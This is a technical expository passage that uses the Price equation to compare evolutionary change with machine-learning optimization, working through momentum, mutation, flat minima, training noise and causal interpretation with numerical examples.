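Momentum's running average consists entirely of past gradients. With a factor of 0.9, the latest gradient counts for 10% of the average, the one before it for 9%, the next for 8.1%, and so on. An average of −2 means that recent slopes were mostly steeper than the current slope of −1.

The stored information can be out of date. If the parameter had just passed the best value, so that the slope was now +1, the gradient would contribute +0.01 but momentum would still contribute −0.18. The parameter would keep moving away from the best value. This movement is still directed change, because information about performance, though old, determined its direction.

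Momentum spreads each gradient's effect over time. The current gradient of −1 moves the parameter by −0.01 in this step, −0.009 in the next, −0.0081 in the one after, and so on. These changes add up to −0.1, the same as a single plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. The −0.18 is bias only because the gradients that produced it were computed before this step. If a thousand updates were treated as a single step, almost all of the momentum would count as the effect of gradients within that step.

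Frank classifies momentum inconsistently. He writes the bias as b = Cβ + γ, where Cβ is the part associated with performance and γ is the part independent of it. In a population, these are Cov(w, Δθ) and E(Δθ), the two parts of the transmission term. He assigns momentum to γ for Polyak's method, with Cβ set to zero, but to Cβ for Adam, with γ set to zero.

The two algorithms do not require this difference. Both use the same running average of past gradients, which Adam also rescales. In Frank's formula for Adam, C is M, the scaling of the current gradient, and β is um/(1 − u), where u is the momentum factor and m is the old average. Applied to Polyak's method in the one-step example, the formula gives C = 0.01 and β = 0.9 × (−2)/0.1 = −18. Their product is −0.18, the same number Frank puts in γ.

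The population definitions don't support the distinction either. For a single network, Cov(w, Δθ) is zero, so all the momentum would be in γ for both methods. Frank avoids this result by giving up the statistical meaning of C and β for single networks, but then the division between Cβ and γ is a matter of choice. He also explains that Polyak's momentum is useful because past movement carries information about performance, which is hard to reconcile with calling that momentum independent of performance. It seems better to treat momentum as performance-related in both methods and to reserve γ for changes such as weight decay.

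### Whether evolution can coast

Grimmer argues that momentum has no counterpart in evolution. In his model, reproduction is asexual and mutations are equally likely in every direction, so a lineage can move only by random drift where the slope of fitness is zero. An optimizer with momentum can keep moving in a consistent direction where the slope is zero, which Grimmer calls "an evolutionary impossibility".

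This conclusion depends on Grimmer's assumption about mutation. The fruit flies discussed earlier evolved smaller wings with very little selection because their mutations were biased. Separate weight decay would also be impossible in Grimmer's model, because it moves parameters even when the slope is zero, but mutation bias is a plausible biological counterpart to it. Mutation bias is a much poorer match for momentum, because the bias would have to be in the direction of recent selection and reverse some time after selection did.

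The conclusion also depends on the value tracked. Suppose an animal's size is the sum of a genetic contribution and half of its mother's size. Selection raises the average genetic contribution from 10 to 11, then stops when the average size is 21. The next generation's average size is 11 + 10.5 = 21.5, the one after that is 21.75, and the average keeps approaching 22. If the value is size, the transmission term is +0.5 in the first generation without selection, a delayed effect of past selection much like momentum. If the value is the genetic contribution, the average doesn't change after selection stops. This example doesn't refute Grimmer's argument, which is about genotypes, but it shows that traits can keep changing after selection stops even if genotypes can't.

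Grimmer repairs Adam by turning momentum into a form of scaling. A population responds more strongly to selection in directions where it varies more. His version, Adam-DLS (named after his Darwinian Lineage Simulations), therefore gives the simulated population extra variance along past gradients. As a result, the update formula multiplies the momentum by a number that depends on how closely the current gradient aligns with it.

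With a single parameter, this number is the current gradient divided by the running average, which is −1/−2 = 0.5 in the one-step example. If we ignore Adam's rescaling and the decay, momentum now contributes 0.5 × (−0.18) = −0.09. Adding the gradient's −0.01 gives −0.1, an ordinary gradient step. If the current gradient is zero, the number is zero and the parameter does not move. The repair therefore removes momentum entirely when there is only one parameter.

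With more parameters, some of momentum's effect remains. Suppose two parameters both have a current slope of −1, but past gradients affected only the first, so the running averages are −2 and 0.

| Method | Change in first parameter | Change in second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ordinary momentum | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Grimmer's version | −0.1 | −0.01 |

Grimmer's version still favours the established direction, but it can't build up speed or keep moving once the slope is zero. In Frank's terms, the systematic part of the step is now entirely Mf, with zero bias.

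Unlike ordinary Adam, Grimmer's version excludes the current gradient and calculates the rescaling only from earlier ones, because a population's variance can't depend on selection it hasn't yet experienced. He also adds random noise according to a rule that represents genetic drift.

He compared noisy versions of plain gradient ascent, Adam and Adam-DLS on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a narrow, curving ridge that leads to a peak. Gradient ascent had to take tiny steps because performance falls so steeply on either side of the ridge, and it mostly wandered at random. Adam and Adam-DLS both passed the test. The momentum multiplier in Adam-DLS averaged 0.91, close to the constant 1 of ordinary Adam, but its standard deviation was 28, so some steps must have been very different from Adam's.

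The test has only two parameters, so it is weak evidence about large networks. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the repaired momentum, because Adam-DLS differs from plain gradient ascent in its rescaling too, and the comparison includes no algorithm that uses the rescaling alone.

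## Finding exploration that the average conceals

In an earlier example, a parent with a value of 1 had offspring at 0.8 and 1.2, so its Δz was zero. If blind mutation does the same to every unit in a population of 1s, the transmission term is zero even though 0.8 and 1.2 have replaced 1 throughout the population.

When the changes from mutation average to zero, the transmission term is also zero, however large the individual changes are. To see the exploration, one has to apply the Price equation to a different quantity.

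### Squared distance from the old average

For the same population, let the value be the squared distance from the old average, (z − 1)². It is 0 for every parent and 0.2² = 0.04 for every offspring, so the transmission term is +0.04, which is the variance of the mutations.

If a unit is at distance d from the old average and a mutation shifts its offspring by e, the offspring's squared distance is d² + 2de + e². The 2de term averages to zero because e does, and e² averages to the mutation variance. The squared distance therefore rises by 0.04 on average, whatever the unit's value or fitness.

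The reference point has to stay at the old average. Take two units of equal weight with values 1 and 3 and fitnesses 0.5 and 1.5, and again let mutation have a variance of 0.04. Both units are at a squared distance of 1 from the old average of 2, so the selection term is zero, the transmission term is +0.04 and the new total is 1.04. But selection has moved the average to 2.5, and the mean squared distance from there is 1.04 − 0.25 = 0.79. If the reference point moves with the average, the transmission term is therefore −0.21, which again hides the +0.04 from mutation.

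Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, uses squared distance to detect stabilizing selection, which removes extreme values on both sides and can leave the average unchanged. This kind of selection makes the covariance between fitness and squared distance negative. Mann adds that higher powers can be tracked in the same way, and that together they describe the whole shape of a distribution.

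Detecting exploration sometimes requires powers higher than the square. Suppose half of a population is at −1 and half at 1, with equal fitness. A quarter of the offspring of the −1s move to −2 and the rest to 0, while a quarter of the offspring of the 1s move to 2 and the rest to 0. Every value in the population is new, but the average is still 0 and the mean squared distance from it is still 1. The mean fourth power rises from 1 to 4.

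### Following the whole distribution

Mann also derives a version of the Price equation for categories such as colours, which have no inherent numerical values. In one example, a shop has equal numbers of red, green and blue balls, and a child takes only red ones. If we code red as 1, green as 0 and blue as 2, the average is 1 both before and after, so the equation shows no selection. With other codings, the average rises or falls.

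Mann instead represents each colour by a list of zeros with a single 1, so red is (1, 0, 0). Averaging these lists over a population gives the share of each colour, and each term of the Price equation becomes a list too. If half of the red balls also turn green, the result is as follows.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Selection term | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
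| Transmission term | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Share after | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Green gains overall, even though the child took no green balls. Three ordinary Price equations, one each for being red, green and blue, would give the same numbers, and Mann acknowledges that the two methods are closely related.

This example involves no exploration, because the shop already had green balls. If the red balls had turned yellow instead, the table would need a fourth column that starts at 0, with 0 in the selection row and +1/2 in the transmission row. When each unit has exactly one type and nothing enters from outside, selection can't raise a share from zero, so a type that appears for the first time must have a positive transmission term.

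The same method works for numbers once they are sorted into ranges. For the population that started at −1 and 1, the transmission entries for −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are +1/8, −1/2, +3/4, −1/2 and +1/8. The positive entries are for the new values, −2, 0 and 2. The ranges have to be narrow enough to separate new values from old ones. A single range from 0.5 to 1.5 would contain 0.8, 1 and 1.2, which would hide the mutations in the first example.

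### What mutation costs on a sharp peak

Squared distance measures how far mutation spreads a population. Using log fitness as the value shows how that spread affects performance. Near a peak at θ = 0, log fitness is often close to −kθ²/2, where k is the curvature, so a large k means a sharp peak. By the same algebra as before, mutation with a variance of 0.01 changes the average log fitness by −k × 0.01/2, which is −0.005 if k is 1 and −0.5 if k is 100. The mutations are identical in both cases, and the transmission term is zero in both if the value is θ itself.

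Mutation lowers mean fitness by as much on the slope of a curved peak as at the top. On the slope, a downhill mutation loses more fitness than an equal uphill mutation gains, so the two don't cancel.

This loss can decide which of two populations survives. Suppose one asexual population is on a sharp peak with k = 100 and a maximum raw fitness of 1.5, and another is on a flat peak with k = 1 and a maximum of 1. Once mutation and selection balance on each peak, the average fitnesses are as follows.

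| Mutation variance | Sharp, high peak | Flat, low peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.427 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.927 | 0.951 |

The population on the higher, sharper peak grows faster and takes over when there is little mutation, but with more mutation the population on the flat peak does. On the sharp peak, selection then raises average log fitness by 0.5 every generation and mutation lowers it by 0.5, while the average of θ stays at 0.

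Biologists call this outcome "survival of the flattest". Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, demonstrated it with computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in identical environments except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common program from the high-mutation population. When the two programs in each of these pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 once the mutation rate was high enough.

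The slower programs were on lower but flatter peaks, so mutations harmed them less. Wilke told Caltech that organisms can, in a way, trade replication speed for robustness against mutations. The 12 pairs were a demanding test because the faster program had its largest advantage in them.

The result is consistent with the earlier haploid example, in which making a mutation less harmful didn't reduce the mutation load. That example had one best type, and a tenth of its offspring were always of a worse type. Robustness does reduce the load if it makes some mutations harmless. If 30% of the mutations had no effect, only 7% of the best type's offspring would be worse, and average fitness at the balance would be 1.86 instead of 1.8. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami (2004) report changes of this size. As programs adapted to a high mutation rate, the average effect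 of a mutation shrank, until in many cases up to 30% of mutations were neutral.

Biological experiments also provide evidence. *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate* (2012) cites one that confirmed the effect in subviral pathogens and another that found selection for robustness in RNA viruses exposed to mutagens.

### One term for each operator

Evolutionary algorithms search for good solutions to a problem by breeding candidates. They usually change offspring by mutation and by crossover, which combines parts of two parents. The Price equation puts both operators into one transmission term, and its value is usually the candidates' score on the problem. (The field calls this score fitness, though the number of offspring a candidate leaves also depends on how the algorithm picks parents.)

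An engineer who runs such an algorithm wants a few excellent candidates and cares little about the average. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, therefore proposed a value that is 1 if a candidate's score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose every parent scores 10, and after mutation 90% of the offspring score 9 and 10% score 12. With the score as the value, the transmission term is −0.7, and mutation looks purely harmful. With a threshold of 11, the term is +0.1, because 10% of the offspring exceed the threshold and none of the parents do.

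Altenberg used this value to compare evolutionary algorithms with random search. The share of the next generation above the threshold is the sum of three terms: the share that random search would give, the average advantage of offspring over random search, and a term that is positive if fitter parents produce offspring with a larger advantage. The last two terms are zero on average unless the operators incorporate some "knowledge" of the scoring function. Each mutation can still be blind. For example, small random changes work well if similar candidates have similar scores, and a programmer who chooses small changes is relying on this.

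His example of failure is a problem in which one candidate scores high and all the others score equally low. Once the algorithm finds the good candidate, selection copies it, so the selection term is positive. But crossover mostly turns these copies into poor candidates, and finding the good one does not improve the search.

Potter, Bassett and De Jong (2003), in *Visualizing Evolvability with Price's Equation*, separated the operators by giving each its own term. With crossover first and mutation second, the equation becomes

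Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔ₁z) + E(wΔ₂z)

where Δ₁z is the change due to crossover and Δ₂z the further change due to mutation. If crossover takes an offspring from its parent's 10 to 12 and mutation then takes it to 11, the changes are +2 and −1. To calculate them, the program has to score each offspring between the two operations, which it would not otherwise need to do.

The separate averages can still conceal exploration, so Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004), in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, also calculated how much each operator's effect varied from one offspring to another. They ran an algorithm with 500 parents and 1,000 offspring per generation on a standard 30-variable problem with many peaks, where the second-best peak is far from the best. They compared fixed-size mutations with mutations whose size adapted during the run, using 100 runs of each.

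With fixed mutations, crossover and mutation both had an average effect near zero, but the effect of crossover varied widely in the early generations. Offspring one standard deviation above the average effect of crossover gained about as much as selection added to the population's average score. This variation doesn't show up in the averages, which made selection seem responsible for all the progress. The effect of mutation hardly varied, so mutation was probably doing no more than local hill climbing.

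Adaptive mutations lowered the average score considerably, though some offspring improved more than with fixed mutations. The algorithm also took longer to reach the best solution. Crossover's effects remained highly variable until about generation 50, which Bassett and colleagues interpret as crossover repairing the damage done by mutation. That is plausible, but the standard deviations don't establish it because they measure only how much the effects varied.

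A standard deviation also counts unusually bad results as much as unusually good ones. Bassett and colleagues note that their plots assume a bell-shaped distribution of effects, which isn't always realistic. Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2005) later applied the Price equation to the upper tail of the population instead, which is closer to what an algorithm's user wants to know.

### Noise in gradient training

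A training algorithm can explore through unavoidable noise or through noise that a programmer adds. Minibatch noise is unavoidable, and according to Frank, its variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples in the batch. If the slopes from single examples have a variance of 4, the average slope has an error variance of 1 for a batch of 4 and 0.04 for a batch of 100. A learning rate of 0.01 multiplies these variances by 0.0001 in the step.

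Kucharavy and colleagues measured this noise in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They held the network's weights fixed and compared the steps that different batches would have produced. The steps pointed in almost the same direction with 1,024 examples per batch, but with 4 examples the most common angle between two steps was about 80 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes minibatch noise as dependent on the current parameters, stronger in some directions than in others, and sometimes correlated from step to step. Unlike noise that a programmer adds, minibatch noise disappears when a network fits every training example perfectly, because the slope is then zero for every example and therefore for every batch.

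Adding the right amount of noise turns gradient training into a method of Bayesian inference. In Langevin dynamics, each step is

Δθ = η∇U + √(2η) ε

where ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the added noise has a variance of 0.02. Let U be the log of the posterior, up to a constant. If U = −kθ²/2, the posterior is a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/k. A gradient step multiplies θ by 1 − ηk, so it shrinks the variance across many independent runs by a factor of (1 − ηk)². The noise then adds 2η. The two effects balance when the variance is 1/k divided by (1 − ηk/2), which is very close to 1/k if ηk is small. The runs then end up distributed like the posterior, although the algorithm never reweighted any hypotheses. (This is also how particle methods can add random movement without losing precision.)

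The learning rate has to be small enough for the curvature, k. At a learning rate of 0.01, the variance is 1.005 when k is 1, very close to the correct value of 1. When k is 100, the variance is 0.02, twice the correct value of 0.01. Reducing the learning rate to 0.001 brings it down to 0.0105.

Under Langevin dynamics, even the average squared distance can fail to show exploration. Suppose many runs with k = 1 have reached the balance. All of them count equally, so the selection term is zero. The averages of θ and θ² don't change, so the transmission term is zero for both, even though every run moves at every step. Giving each operator its own term, as Potter and colleagues do, makes the movement visible. For θ², the gradient contributes −0.02 and the noise +0.02.

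Ordinary minibatch noise is usually much weaker than this. With a batch of 4 in the example above, it adds a variance of 0.0001 per step instead of 0.02, and runs on a peak with k = 1 would settle with a variance of about 0.005 instead of 1. Their spread would therefore be much smaller than the uncertainty about θ. Quadrupling the batch size or quartering the learning rate would reduce the settled variance to about a quarter.

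Frank points out that noise can move a run out of a local optimum and helps most where the slope and curvature are both small. Where noise dominates, one run visits a range of values over time, much as a population contains a range of values at one moment.

### Noisy training and flat minima

A peak in performance is a minimum of the loss, and a sharp minimum has high curvature. The common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

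As with mutation, the same random movement raises the loss 100 times as much at a minimum with k = 100 as at one with k = 1, which suggests that noisy training should favour flat minima. Many researchers also think that networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning they perform better on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) treats these as two separate assumptions, and the evidence for the first is better.

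For Langevin noise, the preference follows from the posterior. If two minima are equally deep, with k = 1 and k = 100, the flatter one is ten times as wide and so has ten times the probability. A run long enough to move between them many times will spend about ten times as long in the flatter one. If ten parameters all differ this way, the ratio is ten billion to one. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) likewise attributes the strength of the preference to the large number of parameters.

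This mechanism differs slightly from survival of the flattest. In the experiment by Wilke and colleagues, the flatter lineage outgrew the other, so its success appeared in the selection term. A single training run has no competitor, so its whole movement is in the transmission term. It ends up in a flat minimum because it leaves sharp ones more easily or finds flat ones more often.

Minibatch noise is harder to analyse because it varies across parameter space. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reviews a series of studies in which training favoured flatter minima, more strongly with smaller batches. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves a similar preference when sharpness is measured in a way that accounts for the model's geometry. The proof assumes zero training loss at every minimum.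 This was true in the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, but not in a large-batch experiment on small photographs, where the paper predicts a weaker preference.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that, among equally good minima, minibatch training tends towards those where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch, rather than towards flat minima as such. These minima are often flat, but they don't have to be. Making the errors in the training labels increasingly uneven across directions led to sharper solutions in all four types of model tested. This account seems better than one based on flatness, because a noisy process is affected by both the amount of noise at a given point and the harm that noise does there.

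Preferring flat minima can also mean accepting a higher loss. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which training with strong noise tends to reach wide basins, while training with weak noise reaches deeper ones. In the table of average fitnesses, the high peak likewise wins when there is little mutation and the flat one wins when there is more.

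Dinh and colleagues objected to the second assumption, that flatness improves generalization. As *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) explains, they showed that the same function can have very different sharpness depending on how the parameters represent it. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, the correct answer is to multiply by 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The loss is zero when a = b = 1 and also when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well, but the first has a sharpness of 2 and the second about 100.

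Some researchers responded with measures of sharpness that don't depend on the representation, and studies using these measures have again found a link between sharpness and generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) accepts that much evidence supports flat minima but argues against preferring them universally, because learning a more complex function may require a sharper minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* adds that the usual account ignores the amount of data, and that flat minima found with little data may generalize poorly. By contrast, *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) notes that many applications have reported better generalization from flatter minima.

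Kucharavy and colleagues suggest a different benefit from the comparison with evolution. Biologists associate a flat fitness peak with tolerance of mutations, so a flat minimum may indicate that a network recognizes each pattern in several redundant ways. To test this, they trained three types of network on eight of the ten handwritten digits and then introduced the other two. The type with the flattest minima did no better on the new digits and learned them no faster, but it performed better when the researchers corrupted up to half of each image.

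The experiment fits their idea but doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. The networks with the flattest minima had also trained on smaller batches and with a tenth of their inputs randomly removed, and removing inputs would itself make a network more tolerant of damaged images. Recognizing new kinds of digit is also a stricter test than the usual one, which uses new examples of familiar kinds.

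Training may not need minibatch noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites work by Geiping and colleagues, who matched the performance of noisy training without minibatch noise by adding a penalty on large gradients from individual batches. A term in the loss can therefore produce the useful effect of the noise, much as L2 regularization can replace weight decay under plain gradient training.

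### Deriving the noise

Frank's force-metric-bias (FMB) law includes a separate noise term, ξ. Frank adds ξ "to complete the FMB law" rather than deriving it from the Price equation, whose two terms already add up to the whole change. Adding it makes sense only if the other two terms represent expected changes. If they represented actual changes, they would already include the effects of chance, and ξ would count those effects twice.

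Grimmer objects that Frank includes the noise to help exploration but doesn't derive it from any evolutionary process. In Grimmer's own model, a very large asexual population evolves without randomness overall because mutations average out. Noise appears when a modeller follows only part of the population.

Suppose a population has a variance of 0.0105 and the modeller divides it into many groups, each with a variance of 0.009. The group averages must then have a variance of 0.0015, since the variances within and between groups add up to the total. If the modeller then follows one group chosen at random, the average shifts by a random amount with this variance. Grimmer identifies this shift with genetic drift.

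A lineage's variance acts as its learning rate, so the rule for the noise in each step is

noise variance = mutation variance − change in learning rate

For example, let the mutation variance be 0.0005 and let the learning rate fall from 0.010 to 0.009. The required noise variance is 0.0005 − (−0.001) = 0.0015. Mutation widens the lineage from 0.010 to 0.0105, and the modeller then has to narrow it to 0.009. (The rule ignores the slight narrowing caused by selection. On a peak with k = 1, including it would reduce the noise variance to about 0.0014.)

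If the learning rate is constant, the noise variance equals the mutation variance. If the learning rate rises, the noise variance is smaller, and because it can't be negative, the learning rate can't rise by more than the mutation variance in one step. From 0.010, it could rise to at most 0.0105. Programmers often raise the learning rate quickly at the start of training, and Grimmer's rule would limit how fast they could do so in a faithful simulation of evolution.

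Another common schedule sets the learning rate to c/t at step t, where c is a constant. The rule then gives a noise variance of μ² + c/(t² + t), where μ² is the mutation variance. As training continues, this variance falls toward μ² while the gradient steps keep shrinking, so noise eventually dominates them.

Grimmer's noise has a different purpose from Langevin noise. At a learning rate of 0.010, Langevin dynamics requires a noise variance of 0.02 to sample the posterior, more than 13 times the 0.0015 in this example. A run that follows Grimmer's rule represents one lineage. Recovering the whole population requires simulating many lineages and weighting each by its accumulated fitness.

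Grimmer illustrates the relation between the two views with a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors and zero at the walls. A large population spreads through the corridors by mutation alone and eventually reaches the exit, with no randomness at the level of the population. But a modeller who follows one lineage and always keeps its central group will never see it leave, because the fitness slope in the corridors is zero. If the modeller picks groups at random instead, the lineage wanders and almost certainly gets out. Grimmer suggests comparing these two ways of choosing groups as a test. Selection is enough to explain a trait that evolves even when the modeller always follows the central group, while drift is essential if the trait evolves only when the choice is random.

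Frank's ξ covers both Grimmer's noise and minibatch noise, but they belong in different terms of the Price equation. Once the mutations have occurred, following one group means reducing the weight of everyone outside it, so the random shift in the average is part of Cov(w, θ). This shift corresponds to the part of genetic drift that comes from luck in who reproduces. Minibatch noise changes the parameters of a network whose weight stays at 1, so it is part of E(wΔθ).

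## Testing whether the term describes a cause or an accounting choice

A transmission term of −0.067 may mean that mutation held a population back, or its value may depend on which of several ways was used to divide up the same change. One can check by recomputing the term with another version of the equation or with other units, identifying what the calculation holds fixed, and switching mutation off.

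### Changing the version of the equation

The standard equation applies selection to the parents' values, z, and weights changes in value by fitness. An alternative version applies selection to the offspring's values, z′, and counts each parent's change at its old share:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

The total is the same because the alternative only moves Cov(w, Δz) from the second term to the first. In the haploid example, type A leaves twice as many offspring as type B, but a tenth of A's offspring mutate to B. The average offspring values are 0.9 for A and 0 for B, so the alternative's first term is 0.5 × 1.333 × 0.9 − 0.45 = +0.15.

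| Version | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz) | +0.167 | −0.067 | +0.1 |
| Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz) | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.1 |

The standard second term gives mutation's effect when selection is also operating, and the alternative second term gives its effect when selection is absent. Without mutation, A would have reached a frequency of 0.667 instead of 0.6, so mutation lowered its frequency by 0.067. If A and B had left equally many offspring, mutation would have lowered A's frequency by 0.05.

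Mutation works against A in both versions, but other conclusions depend on which version is used. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses the alternative version to argue that learning from parents can spread a useful trait without selection. In its example, a nutritious new prey appears, and some animals learn to eat it by themselves. Suppose each animal has a 20% chance of learning alone, and 20% of parents eat the prey. If half of these parents' offspring learn from them and 20% of the rest learn alone, 60% of their offspring eat it, compared with 20% of the other parents' offspring. If all parents have equally many offspring, the share of eaters rises from 20% to 28%.

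If eaters have twice as many offspring as the others, the share of eaters rises to 33.3%. The alternative version divides this increase into +0.053 and +0.08, while the standard version gives +0.133 and zero. Despite the zero, the increase depends on learning from parents, because without it the share of eaters among the offspring would stay at 20%.

The standard term compares each offspring with its own parent. It is zero here because many of the eaters' offspring fail to learn, some of the others' offspring learn alone, and the two effects happen to cancel. The term measures how far offspring depart from perfect copying, and they wouldn't copy perfectly if parents stopped teaching.

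When every Δz is zero, the transmission term is zero in both versions, so exact Bayesian updating of fixed hypotheses passes this check. The two versions also agree for a single training run, but only because its fitness is always 1, which makes Cov(w, Δθ) zero, so their agreement is no evidence about what moved the parameters.

### Changing the units

Suppose an asexual population starts at θ = 0. Every offspring is one point higher or lower than its parent, with equal probability, and each extra point doubles an individual's number of offspring. After one generation, half of the population is at 1 and half at −1. The higher half then leaves four times as many offspring as the lower half, so the average rises from 0 to 0.6. If the units are individuals, the selection term accounts for the whole rise, and the transmission term is zero because the mutations average out.

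Grimmer describes an extreme way to account for the same history, which he calls the pure-drift view. The modeller follows a single line of descent, choosing one offspring at random in each generation. Each lineage is a population of one, so its selection term is always zero and its transmission term is +1 or −1. After two generations, the four equally likely paths end at 2, 0, 0 and −2, which average 0.

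Selection appears only when the modeller combines the lineages. Grimmer weights each lineage by the product of its members' fitnesses, which gives 2 for each of the two paths that first went up and 0.5 for each of the two that first went down. Their weighted average is 0.6, as before. He calls this account "un-illuminating" but completely faithful to what the population did. At the other extreme, the modeller treats the whole population as one lineage, and all the selection takes place inside it.

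The Price equation assigns all the change to transmission and none to selection, both for a lineage in the pure-drift view and for an ordinary training run. The causes differ, because the lineage's steps are blind and the run's steps follow a gradient. One can tell them apart by starting many copies from the same point and averaging their steps with equal weight. Unbiased blind steps average to zero, while gradient steps don't. Weight decay and biased mutation also have a nonzero average, so a further test is to reverse the slope of performance, which changes the direction of the gradient step but not of weight decay.

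The results of both accounts remain true when the units change. Grimmer points out that his lineages are real groups of relatives, so if one evolves a trait within a certain time, that is part of the population's history. The only mistake would be to conclude from one lineage's zero selection term that there was no selection in the population.

### Whether an identity can explain anything

Some critics think that no version of the equation can explain evolution, whatever units it uses. Gardner reports that the evolutionary theorist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to an old football joke in which a player, asked how the team will win its next game, answers, "by scoring more goals than the other team". The answer is correct, but it doesn't explain how the team will do that.

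Gardner replies that this is what a child learning the game needs to know. He thinks the equation's purpose is to define selection in general, which a model of one population can't do. Predicting how a population will change does require such a model, with assumptions about how that population works.

Gardner's reply defends the selection term well but gives the transmission term much less support. He describes transmission as all change that isn't due to changes in frequency. This residual category can include mutation, a better diet and a gradient step, so a nonzero transmission term doesn't identify a cause.

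Frank agrees that the equation is purely descriptive. It calculates fitness from the new shares, so using that fitness to explain the new shares would be circular. He contrasts this with calculations that start from a rule and deduce the outcome. In Bayesian inference, for example, each hypothesis assigns a probability to the data before anyone computes the posterior.

The same distinction applies to transmission. Suppose a biologist measures A's mutation rate as 10% in one experiment and uses it to predict a transmission term of −0.067 in another. The prediction could be wrong, so its success would be evidence about mutation. Calculating −0.067 from the second population's parents and offspring doesn't test a prediction in this way.

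Even a correct measurement can suggest the wrong cause. Birds that lay early in the season typically raise more young, and laying date is partly inherited, yet populations often don't evolve to lay earlier. According to *A generalised approach*, this is often because birds in good condition both lay earlier and raise more young.

In a simplified case, half of the birds are in good condition, lay on day 8 and raise three young. The others lay on day 12 and raise one. Condition isn't inherited, so both groups' offspring lay on day 10 on average. The selection term is −1 day and the transmission term is +1 day. In the alternative version, both terms are zero. The transmission term of +1 day arises because the offspring of early birds don't inherit their parents' good condition, not because a process delays laying by a day each generation.

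Okasha and Otsuka approach this problem with counterfactual methods, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for working out what would happen if someone changed one variable directly. *A generalised approach*, which Otsuka co-wrote, uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Selection for early laying requires an arrow from laying date to fitness. In the example, the only arrows run from a bird's condition to its laying date and its fitness, so making it lay earlier wouldn't give it more young. The paper therefore defines selection by its causal path and warns that selection can affect both terms of the equation.

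### Choosing what to hold fixed

Frank argues that the product rule behind the Price equation supports many causal analyses but doesn't supply their causal content. The rule splits the change in any product bx into bΔx + x′Δb. This split becomes a causal claim only when someone treats b as an effect and specifies which comparison matters.

One of Frank's examples is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to study wage gaps. Suppose one group averages 10 years of education and earns $2 an hour for each year, while another averages 12 years and earns $3 for each. The gap in hourly pay is $36 − $20 = $16. If the two extra years are valued at the first group's rate, they account for $4 of the gap and the difference in rates accounts for $12. At the second group's rate, the extra years account for $6 and the difference in rates for $10. Economists often care most about the part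 due to the difference in rates, because it may reflect discrimination, but its size depends on which group's rate is used to value the extra years.

The $2 that moves between the two parts is the product of the two differences, 2 years × $1. It exists only when both factors change, so the arithmetic can't show which part it belongs to. Cov(w, Δz) switches terms between the two versions of the Price equation for the same reason.

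For small changes, this overlap matters little. If a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, both equal to 1, raising each by 0.1 raises the product by 0.21. Each change alone adds 0.1, and the remaining 0.01 depends on both. Gradient training relies on these partial effects, since each slope measures the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. Frank notes that interactions between parameters make this attribution imperfect, though it usually works well enough.

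With larger changes, people can agree on every number and still disagree about the cause. Suppose A never mutates, but crowding lowers its number of offspring from 2 to 1.9 as its frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.667. B still leaves one offspring. Average fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.6, which is the sum of a selection term of +0.167 and a transmission term of −0.067.

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher would have credited selection with the whole +0.167. He isolated selection by holding the average effects of genes on fitness constant and counted changes in those effects as context. But selection also caused the crowding by making A more common, so one could equally say that selection raised average fitness by only 0.1. Frank sees no way to settle this dispute and recommends understanding both views. Fisher's view isolates selection, while the other view is needed to predict average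 fitness.

### When the term measures the effect of mutation

Iacovacci gives conditions under which the transmission term measures a cause. He treats each mutation as a natural experiment in which the mutant offspring is the treated subject and its parent is the control. If the two differ only by the mutation, the difference in their fitness is the mutation's effect.

His theorem tracks average fitness. With w now standing for a type's number of offspring and w̄ for its average,

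Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wτ)/w̄

where τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a parent's offspring, including the offspring that don't mutate. In the A/B example, mutation lowers the fitness of a tenth of A's offspring by 1, so τ is −0.1 for A and 0 for B. The second term is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.1)/1.5 = −0.067.

Iacovacci acknowledges that this is the Price equation with fitness as the value. He adds the assumptions that allow a causal reading of τ. A type's fitness must stay the same from one generation to the next, one individual's mutation must not affect another's fitness, and whether a mutation occurs must not depend on its effect.

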